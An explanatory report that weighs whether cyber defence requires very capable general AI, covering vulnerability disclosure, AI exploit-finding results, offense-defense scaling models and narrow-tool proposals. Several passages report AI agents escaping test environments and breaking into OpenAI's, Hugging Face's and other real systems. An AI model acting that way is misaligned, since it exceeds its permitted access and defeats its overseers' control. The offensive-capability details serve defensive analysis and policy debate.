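# Does stronger cybersecurity require AI that rivals human intelligence?

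## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who have no right to read, change or destroy them. Programs have done part of this work for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) now does more of it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that defenders use its models for jobs that include reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, validating reported weaknesses and testing repairs.

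The dispute is over how capable and how general AI must be to strengthen cybersecurity. Walden, Chua and Song, in *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, argue that AI able to match people at most intellectual work would widen the attacker's existing advantage, so defenders must adopt it before attackers do. Some AI developers and security experts go further, arguing that only such AI can defend data and software and that society therefore has to accept the risks of building it. Others answer that smaller models, specialised tools, mathematical proof and ordinary security practice are enough. In December 2026, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a remark that supports their case, though he was not taking their side. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in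 AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said that the tools and standards that can protect the country from conventional and AI-powered attacks already exist, and that only the urgency of applying them is new.

### The jobs of defence

Defending data involves a series of jobs done by different people, with the early ones falling mostly to software makers. A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Makers can prevent some flaws by writing in a *memory-safe language*, which rules out most errors in the use of a computer's memory, or by attempting *formal verification*, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise written specification. When a flaw remains, people have to find it, confirm that it is real, decide how urgent it is, and write a repair.

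Whoever runs the software and holds the data does the later jobs, which are installing the repair and preparing for an attacker to get in anyway. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, describes this work in its overview of a widely used security framework. Detecting an intrusion means monitoring systems continuously and collecting their logs. Responding means containing the intruder and finding the root cause, and recovering means restoring service from backups after checking that the backups are sound. Much of what NIST lists under protection has nothing to do with software flaws: giving each employee only the access the job requires, encrypting sensitive data, training staff, and keeping one copy of the data offline. NIST also advises every organisation to keep an inventory of its own machines and programs, for which a spreadsheet may be enough.

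Doing one of these jobs well can partly make up for doing another badly. A hospital that notices an intruder within minutes may lose little through an unrepaired flaw. But a machine that finds many flaws does not help a hospital that has yet to install last year's repairs.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

To see how the jobs connect, suppose that many hospitals use the same program to exchange X-ray images. Each image file begins with its length in bytes. The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, then copies in the number of bytes listed without checking that they fit. If the file is too long, the extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, where the program keeps track of which instructions to run next. By choosing these bytes carefully, an attacker can make a hospital's server run his own instructions and send him the patients' records.

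The missing check is the vulnerability. The attacker's specially built image is an *exploit*, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. The flaw is a *zero-day* until the program's maker repairs it, whether or not the maker knows about it.

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that handles reports of flaws, describes what should happen next. A researcher who discovers the missing check reports it to the maker, or to a coordinator who can bring several makers together if the same code is in several products. In the next step, called *triage*, the maker checks whether the report is real and, if it is, ranks it by urgency against the other reports waiting.

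Triage can take more labour than discovery because false reports can far outnumber real flaws. The *false-positive rate* of a tool is the share of sound pieces of code that it wrongly reports as flawed. If the X-ray program consists of 10,000 pieces, ten of them flawed, a tool that catches all ten with a false-positive rate of 1% will also report about 100 of the 9,990 sound pieces. The maker then has about 110 reports to read, and about ten out of eleven are false.

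Once the maker confirms the flaw, its programmers write and test a *patch*, here a line or two of code that rejects any image too long for its space. The maker releases the patch with a public notice. The flaw also receives a *CVE*, an entry with a public number in the common international list of disclosed vulnerabilities. The number lets security staff in different places be sure they are discussing the same flaw, according to *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, a glossary entry from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation.

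The published patch does not protect a hospital's patients until that hospital installs it. Publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one, notice the added check and work out what it guards against. Security researchers call a flaw that is public but not yet widely patched an N-day. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days.

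### General models, specialised models and narrow tools

Machines can take part in nearly all of these jobs, but they differ a great deal. A *general model* is an AI model trained for many kinds of task. It can be any size, even small enough to run on a laptop. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at a given date, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the model for the "hardest projects". An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it for any purpose.

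A *security-specialised model* is one trained, or further trained, mainly on security tasks. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. A specialised model can still be powerful and dangerous. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered the model only to a small number of approved customers because it was concerned about misuse. This is *restricted access*, in which the developer offers a model, or its security abilities, only to users it has vetted.

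A *narrow tool* is a system, with or without machine learning, that is built for one task or a few and can do little else. Some writers also call small or specialised models "narrow". The standard example of a narrow tool is the fuzzer, a program that feeds millions of random inputs to another program and detects any crashes. A fuzzer might well find the X-ray flaw, because it would eventually produce an image that is too long, but it could not explain the flaw or write the patch.

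In practice people combine these things. A *harness* is the software around a model that selects its input, gives it tools and checks its output. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one. It places a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment and has the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then work on separate files, starting with the likeliest. Each copy reads the code, guesses at possible flaws, runs the program to test its guesses and writes a report. A final copy throws out reports of trivial flaws. For errors in memory use, the harness adds a check by Address Sanitizer, a narrow tool that detects them as the program runs. Carlini and colleagues say this check separated real flaws from imagined ones perfectly. So when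 a model finds a flaw in this way, the result depends partly on the harness and partly on a narrow tool, and it is not obvious how much each contributed.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the models after it

The dispute centred on the model used in that harness, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced this general model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. Carlini and colleagues, who tested it for the company, reported that at a user's direction it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. In one comparison, the team used Firefox flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had discovered.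 Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The comparison measures skill at attack, because Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws and Firefox's maker had already patched them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access first so that they could repair important software before others had similar models. Outsiders could check little of this account at the time, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found and Anthropic would not describe the rest.

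The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has provided some independent evidence. In April it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two general-purpose OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected simulated network, whose designers had not planted a way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

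The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and, as Help Net Security notes, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, though he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. These models also cannot yet crack some targets. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an outside firm's tests the 15 hardest challenges, against fully protected targets, went unsolved.

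### What "rivals human intelligence" could mean

One meaning of "rivals human intelligence" is expert skill at security work. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, used this meaning when he told Axios that Mythos Preview has the skills of an advanced security researcher (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). The other meaning is human-level ability across the board, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Walden and colleagues define AGI as highly autonomous systems that can perform most cognitive tasks as well as humans, and concede that the term's meaning keeps changing. Some would say AGI has already arrived. OpenAI welcomed the "AGI era" when it presented its model in September, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

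Security does not depend on who is right about that label. The hospital in the example needs someone or something that can notice the check is missing and add it, whether or not they can also draft a contract. Other security jobs draw on wider knowledge. Deciding whether to disconnect a server during an intrusion, for example, takes some understanding of what the hospital uses it for, so a person or system with broader abilities may well decide better. Human-level ability in every field matters to the dispute only to the extent that expert security work turns out to depend on it.

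### Four claims

The case for accepting the risks of very capable general AI for the sake of security comes apart into four claims:

1. Adequate defence needs machines with expert-level skill at security work.
2. That skill comes only with general ability.
3. Attackers will have such systems anyway.
4. The security gained outweighs the risk of building systems that escape human oversight.

If the first three hold, the trade-off is necessary, because defenders cannot do without such systems and cannot avoid facing them. Only the fourth would make the trade-off worth accepting. Someone could grant that good security is impossible without such AI and still prefer to live with worse security. Someone could also consistently think that general models are useful to defenders, even the best value for money, but that defenders could manage without them. Most reports of a model's successes are evidence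 about whether it is useful. It is harder to show that a model is necessary, because that takes evidence that lesser means would have failed at the same job.

Whether defence needs expert-level AI depends on what counts as "adequate", which depends on the attackers. Prompt patching is adequate against a thief who tries old exploits on unpatched servers, but it may not be against one who can discover a zero-day overnight. Even then, a defender who detects intrusions quickly and keeps sound backups has ways to limit the damage.

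Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, and that these skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. General ability was therefore enough to produce security skill, at least in this model. This does not show whether a smaller or more specialised system, in a good harness, could find the same flaws.

On the attackers' prospects, Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time until then a "defender's window". But the estimate supports a weaker claim than the one in the list. It measures how far open-weight models are behind the leading developers, so it implies that attackers will soon have what those developers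 have already built. If the developers slowed down, attackers might have to wait longer too.

OpenAI also acknowledges in the same document that AI systems create new dangers when they act beyond their intended boundaries. This has already happened. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. It reports that Anthropic would hold back its newest model for six weeks and limit its own employees' use of it while researchers strengthened the safeguards. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also proposed two ways to slow the whole field, by limiting the computing power that goes into AI research or by blocking new training until matching safeguards exist. Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra have already been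 built, so the open question is who may use them, and for what. Whether to build their successors is still undecided, and the relevant security benefit in that decision is what the next model would add to what defenders can already do with the present ones.

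## The argument that defence needs very capable general AI

Proponents argue that attackers will soon have very capable AI and will use it to strike faster than people can respond. They also say that skill at security grows out of general skill at coding and reasoning, so defenders need the most capable general models too, and need them while attackers still have only weaker ones. OpenAI, which sells the models it recommends, has made the fullest statements of this view. That commercial interest is a reason to check each step separately, since each could be true without the next.

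### Attackers who work at machine speed

In *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 essay, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman based a warning on an incident at the company. A group of its AI agents had broken into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brockman expects ordinary attackers to have similar abilities within months. OpenAI had offered its models' security skills only to vetted defenders, he writes, but other companies have since published open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

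Governments have given similar estimates. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned on 22 June that models capable of serious intrusions were months away from broad availability. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that "capable mid-tier systems" already give malicious groups a meaningful advantage. Her remark suggests that the threat is more pressing but depends less on frontier models. If mid-tier systems are enough for many attackers, those are the systems many defenders are facing.

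One worry about speed is that defenders have too little time to install patches. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine by Estonian officials, bankers and engineers, says the time between a flaw being published and first being exploited has fallen from months to days, and sometimes to hours. Walden and colleagues expect AGI to shorten whole operations from weeks to hours, partly because it could make thousands of attempts with little effort until one works. A hospital that approves patches at a weekly meeting would be too slow to stop an attack that takes a few hours.

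So some of the defender's work has to happen without waiting for a person. That does not by itself require general AI, because a script that installs every patch on release also works at machine speed. Machine-speed defence is one of six policies in the Estonian doctrine. The others include deciding which public services must never fail and enforcing minimum security standards. The doctrine's stated aim is that no single incident should be decisive.

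### Security skill as a by-product of general ability

The claim that defence needs very capable general AI, rather than just machines, rests largely on Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, whose security skills the company says it did not explicitly train. To support this account, Carlini and colleagues compared models by running each one once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash it could cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Two earlier general models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at tiers 1 and 2 combined and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

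One of its finds shows what the added ability might be. FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. The number 65,535 in that table means "no owner". Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that a real slice gets the number meaning "no owner". The program then mistakes an empty place for part of the picture and writes outside its memory. A fuzzer is very unlikely to build such a frame by chance, but a reader who understands both the table and the slice counter can work out that the two will collide. Carlini and colleagues say every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw since 2010, though they judge that it would be hard to exploit.

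This is good evidence that reading code with understanding finds flaws that random testing misses. But it compares Mythos Preview only with fuzzers and people, not with smaller language models, which can also read code. The statement about training is Anthropic's description of its own work, and "not explicitly trained" doesn't rule out learning from the public code and discussion of flaws from which a model learns to program.

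OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models also improved quickly on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the contestant breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version tuned for programming, scored 76% in November. That fits the idea that security skill follows coding skill. It fits less well with the idea that security skill requires broad ability, since the better model was the specialised one. Brockman writes that OpenAI has also begun to train its models specifically to write secure code, which suggests that general progress alone does not supply all the skill needed.

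If AI models do gain hacking skill as a side effect of getting better at programming, any company that publishes a strong open-weight programming model will also publish some skill at breaking into computers, whether or not it means to. The by-product claim therefore supports the prediction that attackers will have capable systems more strongly than it supports the conclusion that defenders can't get the skill any other way.

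### The defender's window

In a blueprint published in October 2026, OpenAI describes a "defender's window" in which advances in AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, which describes how the company repairs its own software, gives two reasons for that advantage. Defenders can give their agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers rely on weaker open-weight ones.

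A diagram on the same page defines the window more exactly. One curve shows the ability of frontier models, a lower one shows the ability that is widely available, and a third shows the ability that defenders have put to use. The window is the area where the defenders' curve lies above the widely available one, so a frontier model that defenders have not deployed does nothing to open it. OpenAI labels the curves as illustrations, not measurements or forecasts.

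OpenAI's own advice on how much of this work needs frontier models is more modest than the argument people build on it. *A call for collective action on cyber defense* states that "status quo security won't be enough", but it recommends that organisations use capable, cheaper models for broad coverage and keep frontier models for the hardest problems. Brockman tried the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol on his personal website. In about 15 minutes it reported 13 weaknesses, including a setting that let strangers forge email in his name, and it then spent about an hour fixing them. The same model failed every run on AISI's hardened network. One small website proves little, and many of the weaknesses were probably harmless on their own, but most organisations have many neglected details of this kind.

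Brockman writes that every organisation will have to automate much of its security work in the coming months to stay secure. He adds that getting capable AI to defenders matters more than which tool they choose, and that classic controls such as network isolation and safe patching will matter more than ever. Toby Murray, a security researcher at the University of Melbourne, is more emphatic that the basics come first. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, he compares AI without them to a robot guard dog defending an unlocked door.

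### What happens when both sides get stronger

The talk of a window raises an older question about conflict: who gains if attackers and defenders both improve? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied this question in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* using a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success based on what each side invests. For software, they measured that success by the number of zero-days the attacker acquires, meaning flaws the attacker has found and the defender has not.

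Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let A and D be the attacker's and the defender's effort, in units that each yield one expected discovery. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker's expected zero-days are:

A × (N − D) / N

The attacker's expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws he finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. That rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and to zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. At high effort the defender has found most of the flaws, so more searching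 leaves the attacker with fewer.

The same shift applies to an attacker who wants only a single zero-day. Two units of effort should be enough when the defender has found five of the ten flaws, but the attacker needs ten units when the defender has found nine.

The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic mechanism still holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as diminishing returns. They conclude that better automatic flaw-finding has an ambiguous effect at first, and that it clearly favours defence only if defenders come to find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Carlini and colleagues make a similar forecast based on the history of fuzzers, which helped attackers, as people had feared, but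 are now a standard defensive tool. They expect language models to follow the same course after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

### How often two parties find the same flaw

How much a defender's search for flaws hinders attackers depends on how often both find the same flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that such overlap is so rare that the search hardly hinders attackers. Ozment (2005) found support for the opposite view, that searching for flaws is socially useful, though he did not consider his results conclusive.

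Better data came in 2017 from Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They obtained a rare sample, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes as 207 exploits that a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016, and checked how many of the underlying flaws had later become public. CyberScoop reports that other people had discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile after one year and about 40% over the full 14 years. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of slides by Herr and Ablon (2017), puts the average life of a zero-day and its exploit at 6.9 years.

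These figures describe a single group's collection and count only discoveries that became public. Healey, a Columbia University researcher interviewed by The Intercept (2017), objected that the more worrying flaws are those that two secretive parties both know about and neither reports. Those cases matter to a spy agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. For a defender, the public figure is closer to the right one, because the maker can fix a flaw once someone reports it.

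Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates among flaws reported to software makers. A second party had found 12.7% of these flaws overall, 10.8% of those in Chrome and 21.9% of those in Android. In those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, objected that the paper's first version counted merged records in Chrome's bug database as rediscoveries, although a merge does not show that two people found the flaw independently. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in that version, and the figures here come from the later revision.

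The two studies sample different flaws, which may explain much of the gap. People who report flaws for rewards tend to search the same popular products at the same time, while the group that RAND studied had reason to look where others did not. Both studies were done before attackers or defenders used capable AI. They show that human searchers, even with fuzzers, fell far short of the saturation at which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model starts to favour defenders. Defenders would have to improve their search a great deal to reach that point.

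### A worked example

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has no place for the work that comes after discovery. It treats any flaw the defender knows about as harmless, when in practice someone still has to write the patch and install it. A small extension repairs this. Let F be the number of flaws, a the attacker's chance of finding each one, d the defender's chance of finding each one, and r the chance that a flaw the defender finds is fixed in time. Then:

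usable flaws = F × a × (1 − d × r)

If r is 1, this is the same formula as before. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for real software.

| Situation | F | a | d | r | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has strong AI | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Only attackers have it | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 180 |
| Both sides have it | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 140 |
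| Both have it, and defenders fix nearly all they find | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 86 |
| Both have it, and the software has fewer flaws | 300 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42 |

In the opening case, the attacker finds 50 flaws. The defender finds a fifth of those, or 10, and fixes half of the 10 in time, leaving 45 usable. When both sides adopt strong AI, the attacker finds 200 flaws, and 140 stay usable. Defenders are worse off, even though they now find three times as large a share of the flaws the attacker finds.

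These figures support the view that defence needs very capable AI. Defenders who refuse it while attackers adopt it face 180 usable flaws instead of 140. To get back to 45 without reducing F, they would have to raise the product of d and r to 0.775, which means finding more than three quarters of the flaws and fixing almost all of those promptly. If d is 0.6, promptly fixing every flaw they find still leaves 80. If only frontier models could find enough flaws, defenders who could not reduce F would need them.

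But finding more flaws does defenders limited good while repair is slow. Suppose both sides in the formula always have equal skill, so that a = d. As skill rises, the number of flaws attackers can use rises until d = 1/(2r), then falls. If defenders fix everything they find in time (r = 1), the number peaks when each side finds half the flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If they fix 95% in time (r = 0.95), it peaks at about 263 of the 1,000 flaws and falls to 50 when both sides find everything. If they fix only half in time (r = 0.5), it never falls, and attackers can use 500 flaws when both sides find everything. Continued improvement in flaw-finding on both sides therefore helps defenders in the end only if they fix well over half of what they find before attackers can use it.

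Machine speed also affects r, because "in time" means before the attacker strikes. Faster attackers lower r even if defenders patch exactly as they did last year. Discovery is already running ahead of repair. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas* (2026) reports on a programme in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits help open-source projects. On 25 October the programme's public tally showed 1,995 findings in 68 projects and 679 patches, of which the projects had accepted 466. Not every finding is a confirmed flaw, and users may not have installed the accepted patches, so r cannot be calculated from the tally.

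General models may shorten that queue. Brockman recommends using them to sort reports and to write and test patches, and Walden and colleagues think AGI could cut patching cycles from months to days. A more capable model would not remove other causes of delay, such as a hospital's reluctance to restart a machine that is monitoring a patient.

The formula has no term for generality. It requires a high enough d and r, or a small enough F, whether these come from a frontier model, a cheap specialised one, a fuzzer, a larger maintenance budget, or a programming language that prevents flaws. The claim that only general AI can supply a high enough d needs evidence from tests of the tools themselves. The formula also leaves out much of security. It treats all flaws as equally dangerous, though one may be enough to empty a hospital's database. It does not account for intruders who steal a password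 and need no flaw, or for defenders who catch intruders before they reach anything valuable.

### If both sides tend to find the same flaws

The example so far assumes that the two sides search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, c replaces d, where c is the chance that the defender finds a flaw given that the attacker has found it. The number of usable flaws is then F × a × (1 − c × r).

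Suppose both sides have strong AI, so that d is 0.6, and c is 0.9. The number of usable flaws then falls from 140 to 110 if r is 0.5, and from 86 to 29 if r is 0.95. Overlap helps defenders most when they repair quickly, because finding the attacker's flaws does little good if half of them stay open. If attackers look where defenders do not and c is only 0.3, the number of usable flaws rises from 140 to 170 at r = 0.5. RAND's one-year figure amounts to a c of about 0.06 for the group it studied, so even instant repair of everything the public found would have left that group with 94% of its stock of flaws.

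Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than people do, because people's habits vary, and they calculate that this would favour the defender. If so, this would weaken the case for always having the most capable model. A defender could run the attackers' own open-weight models on his software before they do, with the advantage of having all the source code. He would still miss some flaws, since two runs of the same model can find different ones. Carlini and colleagues needed about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing under $20,000 in total, and could not have known beforehand which run would find the 27-year-old flaw. Searching repeatedly with a weaker model might raise c for less money than searching once with a stronger one, but that has to be measured.

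### If the leading developers slow down together

The race argument is most convincing when applied to a single company. If one developer stops, its rivals continue, open-weight models keep improving, and attackers end up with about the same abilities, so a in the example hardly changes. Defenders lose whatever that developer's next model would have found, so d falls.

A joint slowdown is different because it may hold back attackers too, so *a* is no longer fixed. How far it does depends on why open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months. If their makers rely on the leaders' published methods and model outputs, they will slow down too, but if they do their own research, they will catch up with the frontier and then pass it. Either explanation is consistent with the current lag.

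Whether a slowdown helps defenders can depend on whether all developers join it, as some more invented numbers illustrate. Continuing at full speed gives the 140 usable flaws of the earlier example. Suppose that after a joint slowdown attackers reach only a = 0.1, while defenders, still improving their use of existing models, reach d = 0.4. Then 80 flaws are usable if r stays at 0.5, and 68 if defenders use the extra time to raise r to 0.8. If developers outside the agreement carry on and bring attackers to a = 0.2 anyway, 160 flaws are usable with r at 0.5, which is worse than not slowing down, and 136 with r at 0.8, which is about the same. Supporters of continuing could fairly reply that newer models might raise r as well. If r reached 0.8 without any slowdown, 104 flaws would be usable.

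The claim that attackers will have such systems anyway holds up in a joint slowdown only if enough capable developers stay outside it, as some people think they would. The Cipher Brief quotes Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House homeland security committee, as saying in June that China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier models. If he was right, an agreement among American companies alone would leave out some of the most important developers, especially those who publish their models' parameters for anyone to use.

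OpenAI's blueprint describing the defender's window also lists "pacing the frontier" among its aims, through collective action by the leading developers, government measures and international collaboration, so OpenAI does not treat defence and slowing down as alternatives. Defenders would keep the models they already have under those proposals, but they would still have limited time to fix flaws. Open-weight developers could still reach the level of Mythos Preview during a slowdown at the frontier, and their models could then find any flaws left unfixed.

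## The argument that narrower tools are enough

Opponents of very capable general AI argue that narrower systems can handle cyber defence at less risk. They use "narrower" to mean several different things, so an objection that refutes one version of the argument may not apply to another.

### Three senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in its *training*, if it learned little outside security; in its *task*, if its operator gives it one bounded job; or in its *authority*, if it is allowed to read and report but not to act.

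A system that is narrow in one sense may be broad in another. A model that a hospital trains only on records of network traffic is narrow in training, but if it can disconnect any machine that behaves oddly, it has enough authority to close the hospital. A small open-weight language model that scans code for missing length checks has a narrow task, but it is still a general model because it learned from text on many subjects and could also summarise a novel. If it finds the flaw in the X-ray program, that is good evidence for small general models but poor evidence for systems trained only on security data. A frontier model that reads all of a hospital's code, logs and email, and answers any question about them but cannot change any settings, is narrow only in authority.

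Of training, task and authority, only training is a property of the model itself. The operator sets the task and authority through the harness and the permissions of the account the model runs under, and the operator or anyone else who gets a copy of the model can change both in minutes. A general model trained further on security usually keeps much of what it knew before, so a security-specialised model may be less narrow than its name suggests.

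### Proposals for AI as a tool

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case for narrow tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes that developers build a growing range of separate services, each with a bounded job, instead of one agent that does everything. One service would build new services, so the collection could eventually do whatever a single general system could. In a talk published by Effective Altruism, he said that "comprehensive" in his phrase "comprehensive AI services" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

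Drexler thinks these services can have broad knowledge while performing a narrow task. His main example is translation. A system that translates any text well has to know something about chemistry, sport and history, yet it only turns one piece of text into another. By the same reasoning, an AI code reviewer could know a great deal about the world and still only turn source code into a list of suspected flaws.

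He also sketches how such services could protect a world with hostile superintelligent agents. Designers would simulate contests between attackers and defenders that favour the attackers, then deploy the successful defences before any real agent could test them. He has mostly physical security in mind. His only point about hacking is that some practical operating systems already offer mathematically provable guarantees. He calls these systems "unhackable", which is an overstatement because a proof covers only the properties in the written specification.

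The defensive services Drexler proposes would perform at a superintelligent level, but he objects to putting that ability into a single self-directed agent. He therefore gives defenders a reason to prefer bounded tasks, but he doesn't show that a weaker model would be enough.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closer to proposing a limit on ability. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts. He is least troubled by systems that are strong in only one, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (intelligent). He considers systems that combine two more useful and riskier, and would permit them with a great deal of care. His "autonomy" corresponds roughly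 to what this report calls authority, and his "generality" covers both training and task.

Claude Mythos Preview would be a difficult case for this scheme because it comes close to the combination that Aguirre wants to stop, at least in cybersecurity. It is general, finds flaws at expert level, and can work overnight without help. Aguirre suggests two alternatives that would suit security. Developers could spend half of a fixed training budget on general knowledge and half on a few skills, which he thinks would produce superhuman ability at those skills and near-human general intelligence. Or they could combine several limited models and ordinary programs into a larger system that people can understand. If such a system acts on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee that gives the probability of a given failure and a reason to believe that figure. For example, a hospital might ask for evidence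 that its monitoring tool will wrongly cut off an operating theatre less than once in a hundred years.

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by staying with narrower tools. One of his examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. It is an impressive precedent, but attackers, unlike proteins, change their behaviour to get past defences, so a tool trained on last year's intrusions may miss this year's.

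Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with an AI's agency than with the breadth of its abilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose "Scientist AI" as a possibly safer path than superintelligent agents. This system would explain what it observes and answer questions without acting on goals of its own. In a hospital, it might estimate the probability that a strange login is an intrusion and leave the staff to decide what to do.

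Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing power to a central authority. He first wrote about this in 2023, in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). In *d/acc*, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", Buterin (2025) develops the idea and counts cyber defence among its main fields. For now, he would build AI as tools rather than as highly autonomous agents.

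One of his suggestions is to make owners legally liable if an AI system hijacks their equipment while doing catastrophic harm. This would strengthen security without any new AI. A hospital that might have to pay for what an intruder did with its servers, for example, would have a strong reason to install overdue security patches.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from critics concerned with AI safety, who told him that his programme might work over half a century, but that AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. He replies that liability should come first, and that if it proves too weak, he would favour having the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. So even a leading advocate of defensive tools accepts that they may not be ready in time unless something slows the most dangerous systems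 down.

### Whether a tool can keep up with an agent

The best-known reply to all these proposals is that agents outcompete tools. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes its definition of a tool from Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea in 2011. Both a tool and an agent work out which action would best serve some purpose. The tool presents the result to a person, while the agent has the authority to carry it out.

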